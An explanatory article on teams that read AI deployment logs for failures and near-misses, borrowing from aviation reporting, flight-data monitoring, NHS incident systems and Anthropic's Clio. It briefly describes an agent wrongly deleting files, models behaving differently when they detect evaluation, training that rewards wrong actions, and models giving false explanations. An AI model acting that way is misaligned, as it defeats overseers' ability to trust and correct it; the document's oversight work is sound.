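# Dedicated teams that analyse AI deployment logs for failure patterns and near-misses

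## What these teams do and what records they work from

Some organisations that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems employ a small group of specialists to read records of what the systems did. The group looks for recurring failures and events that nearly caused harm, then tells others in the organisation what to change. Aviation has used such reports since the 1970s. The practice is new in AI, and many of its ideas come from older industries.

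These teams work from transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one AI run or conversation, covering the inputs, the outputs, any use of tools and, where the company keeps it, the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. A chatbot's transcript is mostly conversation, while the transcript of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, is mostly actions such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. Transcripts still need to be read even when a model was tested carefully before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that most such tests take place in controlled settings and that a model may behave differently on two occasions under the same input.

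### One event, four tasks

In an invented example, an employee asks an office agent with access to the firm's shared drive to clear out last year's draft invoices. Two folders have nearly the same name, and the agent deletes the one with the final invoices. The next morning an accountant cannot find them, and the IT desk restores the folder from the overnight backup. The firm has lost perhaps an hour of work. This is a near-miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a later safeguard. Without the backup it would have been an incident, in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. Laws and public databases differ on where a near-miss becomes an incident.

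The team's first task is collecting, which means hearing of the event at all. This could easily fail here, because the accountant has her folder back and little reason to report the event. A team that depends on one channel will miss many events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an emergency-room study in which staff reports were the most frequent source of new incidents, but reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers added to them. For the office agent, the extra channels might be the IT desk's list of restored folders and an automatic search for large deletions. A team's coverage is the share of all activity whose records it receives and examines.

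Someone on the team then writes up the event as a case that a stranger could understand a year later, with the transcript, the agent's settings and the accountant's description of what happened in her own words. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a US report on hospital care, recommends storing the original narrative beside whatever codes and categories the analyst assigns, so that later researchers can go back to it. When the categories change, analysts need the narrative to re-sort the cases.

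For analysis, the same report sets out a model of how an event unfolds, and the folder incident fits it well. An initial failure (the agent picked a folder by its approximate name) is followed by a dangerous situation (the backup is now the only copy), an inadequate defence (the delete tool did not ask for confirmation), and a recovery (the accountant noticed in time). The analyst then searches the stored transcripts for similar events. Suppose she finds fourteen more wrong deletions over three months, all involving similar names, two of them in folders that the backup did not cover. That pattern is a better argument for changing something than the single incident was.

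The last task is to share the finding. The engineers who maintain the delete tool, the people who train the model and the people who write its tests all need it, and the staff who use the agent should probably hear of it too. Wei and Heim describe the full cycle in mature industries as reporting an incident, investigating, classifying and analysing it, then making a change and monitoring it. They judge that this cycle is not yet mature in AI.

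### What a usable record holds

An analyst can't rely on repeating the request to reconstruct the deletion, because the agent may act differently the second time. Any details missing from the record may therefore be lost permanently.

| Field | What the analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tell whether the fault arrived with an update, or whether the current version still has it |
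| Instructions, from both the company and the user | Separate an agent that misread a clear request from one that followed a bad request |
| Tool calls and their results | Find the action that did the damage, without relying on the model's own summary |
| Safeguards active at the time | Know whether a safeguard failed, was off, or never existed |
| Outcome | Tell a near-miss from an incident, or decide which case to look at first |
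| Who noticed, and how | Judge whether a safeguard or plain luck prevented the harm |

People tend to leave out the last field. The Institute of Medicine complained that hospitals made too little use of information about recovery, although a near-miss shows both a weakness in the system and what made up for it. If the accountant found the gap only because she happened to need an invoice that day, the firm has learnt that nobody was checking.

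Some published guidance suggests the same fields. Wei and Heim note that a near-miss report needs supplementary detail, such as information about the user and the exchanges between users or systems. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) recommends logging and lists version history and metadata as helpful to incident responders. Collecting all of this in one place is hard. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report described trouble with logging across distributed infrastructure, and even the records of the invented folder are split between the agent's transcript, the file server's log and the IT desk's ticket.

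### Four kinds of record

Transcripts come from four settings, and a figure from one of them can badly mislead about another.

A deployment log is the record of an AI system in real use, made up of stored transcripts and system records from both public and internal use. Public use produces the widest variety of requests but also raises the most privacy problems. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. When another firm builds a product on a model, the model's developer may not know how people use the product unless that firm passes the information on. A company's internal use is easier to study because analysts can ask their colleagues what they wanted the agent to do.

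In a test before release, someone has designed the task, so the analyst knows what a good run looks like. The test often runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. But Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not. Test transcripts that show no failures are therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in deployment than they seem.

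In a training run, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. A wrong deletion during training may destroy nothing of value and still do damage. If the scoring program checks only that an invoice folder was deleted, a model that deletes the wrong one earns full marks and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. The rate of such mistakes in training can't be used to estimate how often customers will encounter them, because the model is still changing and the training tasks differ from customers' tasks.

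Transcripts have much the same form in all four settings. A program that searches one kind can search the others with some adjustment, and an analyst who has learnt to read one kind can read the rest. A company therefore has good reason to use the same tools, and often the same people, for all four.

### Pattern analysis and the work around it

Pattern analysis looks across many events for what recurs. Live monitoring, incident response and incident review use the same transcripts for other purposes.

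Live monitoring happens while the agent works or shortly after. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads transcripts and flags those that match a description of trouble, such as "the agent deletes more than a hundred files". Flagged transcripts then go through triage, the first decision on how serious each one is and who must look at it. Most flags may be wrong. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, gives an example from face recognition: at 15 public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. The system's precision, the share of flags that were real, was under 9%. Lowering the threshold to raise recall, the share of real cases found, brings in still more false alarms. Dietterich thought that an organisation could cope with such a system if people checked every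 alarm and also looked for patterns among the alarms.

When a flag is real, incident response begins. The case is escalated, or passed to someone with the authority to suspend the agent's permission to delete, who does so and restores the folder. Days later, an incident review examines why this one event happened and what should change. The pattern analysts compare the review's findings with the other fourteen cases and find that every case involves two similar names. They can then write a new description for the monitor ("the agent deletes one of two folders with similar names without asking"), which may catch the sixteenth case before anyone notices that the invoices are missing.

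The Institute of Medicine argued against relying only on reviews of individual incidents. Learning one incident at a time is reactive and uses most or all of the money available for improvement, and reviewers already know the outcome, which biases how they judge the choices that led to it. Causes that lie in the system rather than in one person's mistake often become visible only in a large collection of incidents. Individual reviews are still needed for grave failures that have happened only once, because a single case does not form a pattern.

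### Why near-misses, and what a count can mean

Near-misses are far more common than harmful events. The Institute of Medicine estimated that they are 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that harm a patient. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 times, and also a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* covers 739,846 incidents with a recorded degree of harm. Of these, 94.2% involved low or no physical harm, which is a broader category than near-misses. All these figures come from health care or other older fields, and Wei and Heim apply the argument to AI only on the condition that AI failures occur in similar proportions.

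Studying near-misses prevents harm only if they share causes with the events that do harm, which safety experts have mostly assumed since the 1930s. In 2004, the Institute of Medicine found this documented only in transport, where railway near-misses and injurious accidents had broadly the same pattern of causes. It was not firmly established in health care. In one study of medication errors, modest and massive overdoses had the same underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drugs, but modest overdoses were more likely to end in harm because staff were more likely to carry them out. An AI team's near-miss records are likely to be skewed in a similar way, with too many of the failures that are easy to see. If an agent wipes a whole drive, people will notice within minutes, but if it deletes a single folder that nobody opens until the annual audit, the folder may be unrecoverable by then.

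NHS England's *NaPSIR workbook commentary* (2022) states that "Increases in the number of incidents reported generally reflects an improved reporting culture", and warns against treating a rise as a loss of safety or a fall as a gain. Suppose the office team counts 15 wrong deletions in one quarter and 40 in the next. The agent may have got worse, but staff may also have learnt where to send reports, a new monitor may be catching deletions that were previously missed, or the firm may be running the agent three times as often. The team can separate these explanations, at least roughly, by running the same search over a random sample of transcripts from each quarter and comparing rates per thousand runs.

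### Where the idea came from

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, brought to AI a line of research that began partly as a response to the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that sufficiently complex systems cannot avoid catastrophic accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that ran dangerous technology and mostly did avoid such accidents, including nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Researchers credit these "high-reliability organisations" with five habits. The organisations study every known failure and near-miss; distrust simple explanations and hire people who will disagree; keep a small group with a deep awareness of current operations; practise dealing with surprises; and let anyone halt operations, while circulating descriptions of near-misses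 widely instead of along a fixed reporting path.

The small group is the closest precedent for a team that reads transcripts. Its members keep checking whether the system's behaviour follows from its known inputs or whether something else is causing it. Such organisations also treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Dietterich's revised version, *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), explicitly applies this to an absence of anomalies and near-misses. He also proposed that AI systems themselves should watch the human organisation for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to stop operations, which goes further than most transcript-reading teams would need.

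Two years later, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) listed 15 recommendations for engineering teams, organisations and whole industries. Three of them together nearly describe the work of these teams: audit trails with tools to analyse them, extensive reporting of failures and near-misses, and internal boards to review problems and future plans. Shneiderman based the idea of audit trails on aircraft flight recorders and wanted the boards to meet monthly. He was aware of the objection that most software teams, given how fast they work, would regard all this as a luxury.

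NIST's generative AI profile made near-misses part of official, though voluntary, US guidance in July 2024. One of its suggested actions is for organisations to have standing rules for logging and following up the errors, near-misses and harmful effects that people report in a generative AI system. NIST lists this action under the risks of false output and unreliable information, not under the risk of an agent taking a harmful action. Neighbouring items call for root-cause post-mortems and assessments of whether the response to an incident worked. The action on near-misses does not assign the job to a particular team or define what a record must contain.

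### Three recurring difficulties

In 2025 NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The complaints that Rao and colleagues report from the workshops concern only systems in use, but there is little reason to think that records of tests or training runs are easier to work with.

Participants found it hard to hire qualified analysts or train existing employees, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts ends up with blind spots and overconfidence. That expertise is also easy to lose. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a study of software engineers, found that staff turnover and fragmented documentation undermine attempts to learn systematically from failures. If the analyst who remembers the fourteen earlier deletions leaves, the rest of the team may not recognise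 the fifteenth as a repeat.

These teams also need to finish their analysis before it goes out of date. Analysts do not read faster when a company doubles its number of users, and vendors keep releasing new versions and features. An excellent account of how an agent confuses folders is much less useful if the company has already replaced the agent.

The third is producing findings that someone can act on. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Writing specific findings helps. Instead of reporting that "the agent sometimes deletes the wrong thing", the team can write "in fifteen cases the agent chose between two similar folder names without asking, so make the delete tool show the full path and wait for a yes", which gives an engineer a definite change to make. Someone must then take responsibility for the change and check some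 weeks later that the wrong deletions have stopped.

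## Airline and hospital teams: the older practice

The best-known system for collecting near-misses, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), grew out of a crash that followed a similar near-miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of NASA's safety newsletter, reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, told its own pilots about the near-miss, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

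The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. Pilots who have broken a flight rule have reason not to tell the FAA, which enforces the rules, but NASA has no power to punish them. According to its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA expected that guaranteeing anonymity would bring in more information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976.

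### How a report becomes a warning

Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send ASRS a report online or by post. Two analysts read it within five working days, put it in a broad category and decide how much more work it needs. If it describes a hazard that could soon endanger someone else, they send an alert to an organisation that can act on it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter.

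One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while they wait, because the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for it. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a large "X" on a piece of pavement so that crews would not mistake the area for an active taxiway in bad weather. NASA counted 8,846 reports and 36 alerts in February 2026, or roughly one alert for every 250 reports.

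The remaining work is slower. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. ASRS then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address, which serves as a receipt, and deletes the identifying data from its files. Analysts combine multiple reports of the same event into one record, code it under standard categories and check the coding. ASRS adds the finished record to a public database and destroys the original report. The database holds narratives as well as codes, so later researchers can re-sort the cases, as the Institute of Medicine wanted for hospitals, but they can't ask the reporter new questions.

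ASRS also answers urgent questions from government agencies, usually within two to ten business days, and publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports. It has been studying encounters with wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft, since 2007.

NASA employs retired air traffic controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots to read the reports. Together the analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience. A former controller can recognise a dangerous clearance in a short report, where a newcomer might see only a clerical error.

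Speed matters for the same reason. If ASRS had existed in October 1974 and the United crew had written to it at once, an analyst would have read their account about five weeks before the TWA crash. Reading reports that quickly has become harder because ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, up from about 400 in its first days. It copes partly by reading every report quickly, assigning it a broad category, and coding in detail only those that merit it.

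NASA says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. The case for the system is therefore based on specific changes like this one and on people's continued willingness to report.

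### Warnings without the power to enforce

ASRS cannot order an airport to fix a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that NASA does not verify the reports, so the recipient of an alert has to find out whether the problem is real. When ASRS sent an alert about ground traffic at Charlotte airport, the airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions and began working with its controllers on the problem. This arrangement keeps ASRS independent and lets it send warnings quickly, but it relies on recipients to investigate and act.

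Organisations don't always act on safety warnings, even from a body much more powerful than an airline or hospital team. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot compel the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to adopt them. The NTSB cited the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause of the collision between American Airlines flight 5342 and an Army helicopter. One of those recommendations concerned equipment that shows crews nearby air traffic. In an NTSB simulation, such a system would have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

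The protection that ASRS offers reporters is also more limited than the word "confidential" suggests. Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it may still have a violation on record. The FAA will impose no fine and suspend no certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
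- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

The FAA also promises not to seek reports from NASA or use them in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of the same violation another way, it can still investigate, and the pilot then shows the returned strip to claim the waiver.

This offer probably affects what people report. A pilot who drifted off an assigned altitude benefits from reporting it within ten days, but a passenger who noticed a badly lit sign gets nothing for reporting it. The number of ASRS reports on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how often the problem occurs.

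### The flights that nobody reported

A reporting system depends on somebody noticing an event and deciding to report it. Airlines also use flight-data monitoring, in which software searches recordings of routine flights for signs of trouble, including flights on which nobody reported anything. This is aviation's closest parallel to the analysis of deployment logs. The International Civil Aviation Organization made it a standard for air transport in aircraft over 27 tonnes from January 2005, and UK law followed, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority explains in *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013). In the United States, the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a voluntary version in which airlines share anonymised, combined figures with the regulator.

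A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, height, flap setting, pitch and the force of the touchdown. Staff collect the memory card at the end of the day or every few days, or the aircraft sends the data over a wireless link. A program then compares the measurements with thresholds and counts each crossing as an event. An airline that requires its aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet might set thresholds at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet. An aircraft that is still not ready at 600 feet has strayed much further from the procedure than one that was a few seconds late.

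The threshold for flagging an event determines whether the analyst sees near-misses or damage. *Flight data monitoring analysis techniques and principles* (2021), by the EOFDM, a voluntary forum of European operators, uses hard landings as an example. If the manufacturer's limit is 2.1 g, a threshold below that shows how close ordinary landings come to the limit, while a higher one picks out only landings that require a maintenance check, when the structure may already have been damaged.

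The same forum offers a severity scale based partly on cockpit terrain warnings. A "sink rate" alert is level 1. A "pull up" alert is level 2, where analysts would normally look for the root cause of each event. An actual near-collision with the ground is level 3 and requires a full investigation. The forum warns against confusing these levels with risk, because a program assigns the level from the recorded values alone, while judging risk also requires considering the weather, the traffic and what the crew was doing.

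### Checking the rule, then asking the crew

The EOFDM recommends testing a new rule on two sets of flights before an airline relies on it. The first set contains flights on which the event definitely occurred, for instance because a crew reported it, and shows how many real events the rule misses. The second is an ordinary week or month of flights, and shows how many false alarms an analyst will have to check. These tests measure what AI teams call recall and precision. An airline can often reduce false alarms by requiring the condition to last, so that a momentary spike in the data doesn't trigger a rule for excessive taxiing speed.

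False events still get through. In one case, a rule for measuring how quickly helicopters pitched at take-off relied on ground speed. One aircraft did not record ground speed, so for many of its flights the program returned a pitch rate of zero that was not a real measurement. The fix was to use airspeed instead and widen the range in which the rule applied. Because such faults can appear at any time, analysts mark events as valid or invalid before using them in statistics, and they check every severe one.

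The UK Civil Aviation Authority wants a flight data team to include a practising or very recent pilot to interpret the flight operations, because that person knows the routes, the airfields and the handling of the aircraft. All members of the team should also get at least basic training in analysing flight data, and they need protected time for the work. In the authority's experience, programmes with too few staff usually underperform or even fail.

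A valid event shows only what the aircraft did, so someone has to ask the crew why. US programmes give this job to a "gatekeeper". The National Business Aviation Association, a US trade body, advises in *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program* that the gatekeeper may be an ordinary pilot or a member of the safety team, but should not be a manager who can hire, fire or discipline. The gatekeeper may also check radar and voice recordings, in case a misunderstood radio call led to the event. Afterwards, according to the pilots' association AOPA, the gatekeeper discards the data that identify the crew, and nothing goes on the pilots' files.

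This arrangement protects crews best when only the gatekeeper can match a flight to its pilots, because managers then cannot get the names from anyone else. A US Department of Transportation rule also bars the FAA from using data from approved programmes for enforcement against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives an example of a finding that led to a change. An analyst reviewing abandoned landings found one in which the crew took more than 30 seconds to raise the landing gear after setting the flaps. The airline added abandoned landings to its next round of simulator checks, where crews saw how easily they could forget the gear if one pilot failed to call out that the aircraft was climbing. After such a change, the authority expects an airline to keep monitoring the original problem and to look for new hazards the change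 may have created. If managers decide to do nothing about a hazard, they should record their reasons, and a senior safety board should audit those decisions.

### When a rise is more than chance

An airline that finds 20 events in one month and 30 in the next has to decide whether anything has changed. It usually starts by dividing the number of events by the number of flights to get a rate per 1,000 flights. It then estimates how much that rate would vary by chance.

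In an invented example, an airline has a long-run baseline of 3 hard landings per 1,000 flights. It analyses 5,000 flights in a month, so it expects about 15 hard landings. If such events occur independently and at a steady underlying rate, the monthly count has a standard deviation (often called sigma) of about the square root of the expected number. The square root of 15 is about 3.9. A common rule treats a month as a signal if it lies more than three standard deviations above the baseline. Expressed as a rate, with *u* for the baseline and *n* for the number of flights in thousands, the rule is:

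upper limit = *u* + 3√(*u*/*n*) = 3 + 3√(3/5) ≈ 5.3 per 1,000 flights

| Month (invented) | Flights analysed | Events | Events per 1,000 flights | Upper limit | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,000 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.3 | No |
| April | 5,000 | 30 | 6.0 | 5.3 | Yes |
| July | 8,000 | 24 | 3.0 | 4.8 | No |

March's rate is above the baseline, but chance could easily explain it. April needs an investigation. July has more events than March but a lower rate, because the airline flew more, so a manager who looked only at the counts would think that landings had got worse. The limit is also tighter in July, because chance affects the rate less when there are more flights.

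A signal can occur by chance. With an expected count of 15, chance alone produces 27 or more events about once in 300 months, so an airline that tracks a hundred such rates would see a false signal about every three months. A genuine signal may also have a harmless explanation, such as a month of bad weather or a new route with a short runway. The EOFDM therefore recommends comparing similar flights, for example by grouping them by aircraft type, route or runway.

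The forum also insists on dividing by the number of flights analysed, which may be smaller than the number flown. Suppose the invented airline flies 5,000 flights in August, but faulty recorders lose the data from 1,000 of them, and the other 4,000 contain 24 events. Dividing by 5,000 gives 4.8 events per 1,000 flights, which looks unremarkable, but dividing by 4,000 gives 6.0, which is above the limit of 5.6 for that many flights. An AI team makes the same mistake if it counts failures in the transcripts it received but divides by all the runs.

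Calculating a rate for the wrong group can hide a problem. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, investigators found that the airline had an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09 there. The airline had calculated its rates by airport, and Bristol as a whole did not stand out. It had also never set a rate of hard landings above which it would act. In response, the UK Civil Aviation Authority recommended that operators analyse landings by runway and set such limits.

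In an invented example, 500 of an airport's 5,000 landings use one runway and include 6 hard ones, while the other 4,500 include 12. The average for the whole airport is 3.6 hard landings per 1,000, well within the limit of 5.3. The rate on that one runway is 12 per 1,000, above even the looser limit of about 10.3 that applies to so few landings.

### The health service's reports

The National Reporting and Learning System collected reports of safety incidents from the health service in England and Wales, an idea borrowed from aviation. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) gave a figure of 1.7 million incidents. About a fifth of them, some 340,000, were falls, a problem every hospital already knew about.

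Carl Macrae, a psychologist at Oxford who studies safety in several industries, thought that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation. At an airline, a staff report is only the start of an investigation by trained people with the authority to obtain changes. The health service had concentrated on forms, categories and databases, which Macrae summarised as "we collect too much and do too little". He recalled that in 1989 British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of purely historical interest, and argued that hospitals had built similar archives without the investigators.

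Macrae traced part of the problem to a very broad definition of what staff should report, which covered any unintended event that did or could lead to harm. Airlines tell their staff more precisely what to report, with a catch-all category for unexpected events, and worry about receiving too many reports, whereas hospitals tended to celebrate a rising total. Macrae noted that when staff keep reporting the same kind of event, the organisation is good at reporting but is learning poorly from the reports. He suggested counting common falls another way and keeping the reporting system for serious or unexpected events.

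Macrae also considered the number of reports a particularly poor measure of safety, because staff may stop reporting a hazard once they get used to it. Airlines can rely on rates because a flight-data program applies the same rule to every flight it receives, so the airline knows how many flights it checked and found normal. A hospital does not know how many incidents its staff saw but did not report.

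Who reads the reports matters too. Staff in many hospitals reported to their own supervisors, who could filter bad news before it reached senior managers or use a report to punish its writer. Macrae wrote that in airlines an independent safety team normally runs the reporting system and answers directly to the board, and that managers have to account for the improvements they make after an investigation.

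Macrae's article is a commentary and does not measure how much either industry learns. In it, he welcomed the idea of an independent national investigator for patient safety, which was the main proposal of a parliamentary inquiry he had advised. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, agreed that health care had concentrated on reporting incidents instead of responding to them, but saw special value in large collections of reports for drawing attention to risks. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a research group replied to Macrae that it had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for learning from them. The group agreed that collecting more reports should not be the goal, but saw an opportunity in targeted reporting.

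The two positions are compatible. Analysts can learn much more from a large archive by searching it to answer a specific question than by counting whatever reports arrive. Someone still has to investigate what they find and change how the hospital works.

Macrae reported that the government accepted the proposal and expected to have an independent investigator in place in England by April 2016. NHS England has since replaced the reporting system with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which grades physical and psychological harm separately. At the early 2026 rate, NHS England still records nearly three million incidents a year, so the new service needs at least as much selection and investigation as the old system did.

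### Where the parallel with AI is weak

Hospital staff have some reason to be wary of lessons from aviation, and AI teams should be equally careful with them. Macrae and Stewart observed in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* that oversimplified examples, often from aviation, can frustrate clinicians, although they still thought health care had more to learn from other industries.

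The most important difference is that AI has no agreed parameters. A flight manual gives the speed above which a pilot must not extend the flaps, but no manual specifies how far an office agent may depart from a vague instruction before it counts as an event. A team can write its own definition and have an AI monitor apply it, but two companies will probably write different ones, so their event rates will not be comparable. AI transcripts can offer the wide coverage of flight data, but reading them often takes the judgement that an ASRS analyst applies to a written report.

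Some airline practices can still help AI teams. When neither the manual nor the airline's procedures gives a limit, the EOFDM forum suggests using the statistical distribution of ordinary flights to decide what counts as normal. An AI team could do the same with, for instance, the number of files an agent deletes in one task. It could also follow the forum's advice and record the reason for each threshold and the date of every change, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new threshold for a trend.

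Choosing a denominator for failure rates is also harder for AI agents than for flights. Flights differ in length, but each has one take-off and normally one landing, so hard landings per 1,000 flights is a meaningful figure. An agent run may be anything from a single answer to a day's work with thousands of actions. If employees start giving an agent longer tasks, its failures per run may rise even if it has become more reliable at each step.

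Analysts of AI logs also have no good equivalent of the gatekeeper's conversation with the crew. They can ask a model why it deleted a folder, but the model may produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause. The person who gave the instruction is often a better source, but may need the same protection as a pilot, especially if the transcript shows a mistake that a manager could punish.

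An AI company can replace a model, its instructions or its tools within weeks, and each replacement may make the old baseline useless. Airlines also change their aircraft and procedures, but an airline may fly much the same fleet for years. Even so, the EOFDM warns that a rule may give different results on two aircraft of the same model if their equipment differs slightly, and it recommends retesting the rule on each configuration.

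The invented airline's formula can be used to estimate how many runs a team needs to detect a rise in failures. Suppose an agent has a baseline of 3 wrong deletions per 1,000 runs, and a new version raises the true rate to 4. The observed rate will typically reach the three-sigma limit only after about 27,000 runs. A popular chatbot may have that many conversations in minutes, but an internal agent that handles 500 tasks a day would need 54 days, and the company may have installed another version by then.

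## Anthropic's Clio: grouping conversations to find unnamed problems

A flight-data program finds only the events that someone has written a rule for. Most AI monitors have the same limit, so they miss problems that nobody at the company has thought of. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built Clio to look for such problems in its deployment logs. Clio sorts a large sample of conversations into groups by subject and names each group, and a person then looks through the names for anything odd. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described the method, its prompts and their tests of it in *Clio*. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

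Anthropic chose not to simply read the conversations because people send Claude millions of messages a day, many of them private, and some would distress a reviewer who had to read them for hours.

### From a sample to a list of topics

Each run starts with a random sample. For its survey of common uses, the team took a million conversations from one week in October 2024. All of that year's published results come from individuals using the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the public chat service, and leave out business customers.

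Analysts can sample whole conversations, which gives each one the same chance of selection, or they can pick Claude's replies at random and keep one per conversation, which makes a conversation with 20 replies about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Someone looking for faults that develop over a long session would probably prefer to sample replies. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics or voting.

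Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, then reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, usually what the user wanted overall, in at most two sentences. Tamkin and colleagues call each such attribute a facet, and a run can extract several, including the language and a score for how concerning the conversation is. The model's instructions are to leave out names, places and other proper nouns but to be specific about anything harmful.

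Another model turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that can be treated as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings lie close together, even when they share few words.

A standard method, k-means, divides these points into *k* clusters, and *k* may be in the thousands. The program places *k* centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because someone running many accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

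A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart.

Nobody wants to read thousands of names in a row, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until few enough categories remain at the top. Each level is smaller than the one below by roughly the same ratio:

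ratio = (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1))

Here *n*_base and *n*_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top, and *L* is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters. The analyst can browse the result as a tree or map, and colour the map by facets such as language or growth.

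### Five conversations become one label

The five people in this invented example lost files after running a clean-up command from a chatbot, and they return to the chatbot for help. Nobody at the company has listed this kind of file loss as a problem. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector has two numbers instead of 768.

| Conversation (invented) | The model's summary | Vector |
|---|---|---|
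| A bookkeeper in Leeds has lost a client's final invoices | Recover a folder deleted by a clean-up command | (0.9, 0.8) |
| A student, writing in Spanish, has lost a thesis chapter | Recover a document after a script deleted old drafts | (0.8, 0.9) |
| A photographer has lost the originals from a wedding | Restore photos deleted by a script for removing duplicates | (0.9, 0.9) |
| A charity's treasurer has lost a list of donors | Restore a spreadsheet after a bulk deletion | (0.7, 0.8) |
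| A retired teacher has emptied the wrong folder | Undo a command that emptied a folder | (0.7, 0.6) |

The centre of the cluster is the average of the five vectors, (0.8, 0.8). A sixth person asks which backup drive to buy, and the summary of that conversation has the vector (0.2, 0.7). It is about 0.61 from this centre but only 0.1 from the centre of a cluster about buying computer equipment, at (0.2, 0.6), so it is assigned to that cluster. The naming model receives the five summaries along with nearby ones and names the cluster "Recover files lost after running clean-up commands".

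The summary rightly omits Leeds, the client and the wedding, but it also omits the fact that the chatbot supplied the commands, which a near-miss team would want to know. The usual question covers only the user's request, and Clio's published instructions for the summarising model include avoiding mention of Claude. An analyst might still wonder why so many people were losing files this way, but to find the cause they would need to run Clio again with another question, such as whether the user is describing damage from earlier advice. Clio doesn't need a list of problems, but somebody has to choose the question, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this choice influences which conversations end up close together.

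### How well the sorting works

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful subjects. The team attributes the fall partly to overlapping subjects and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

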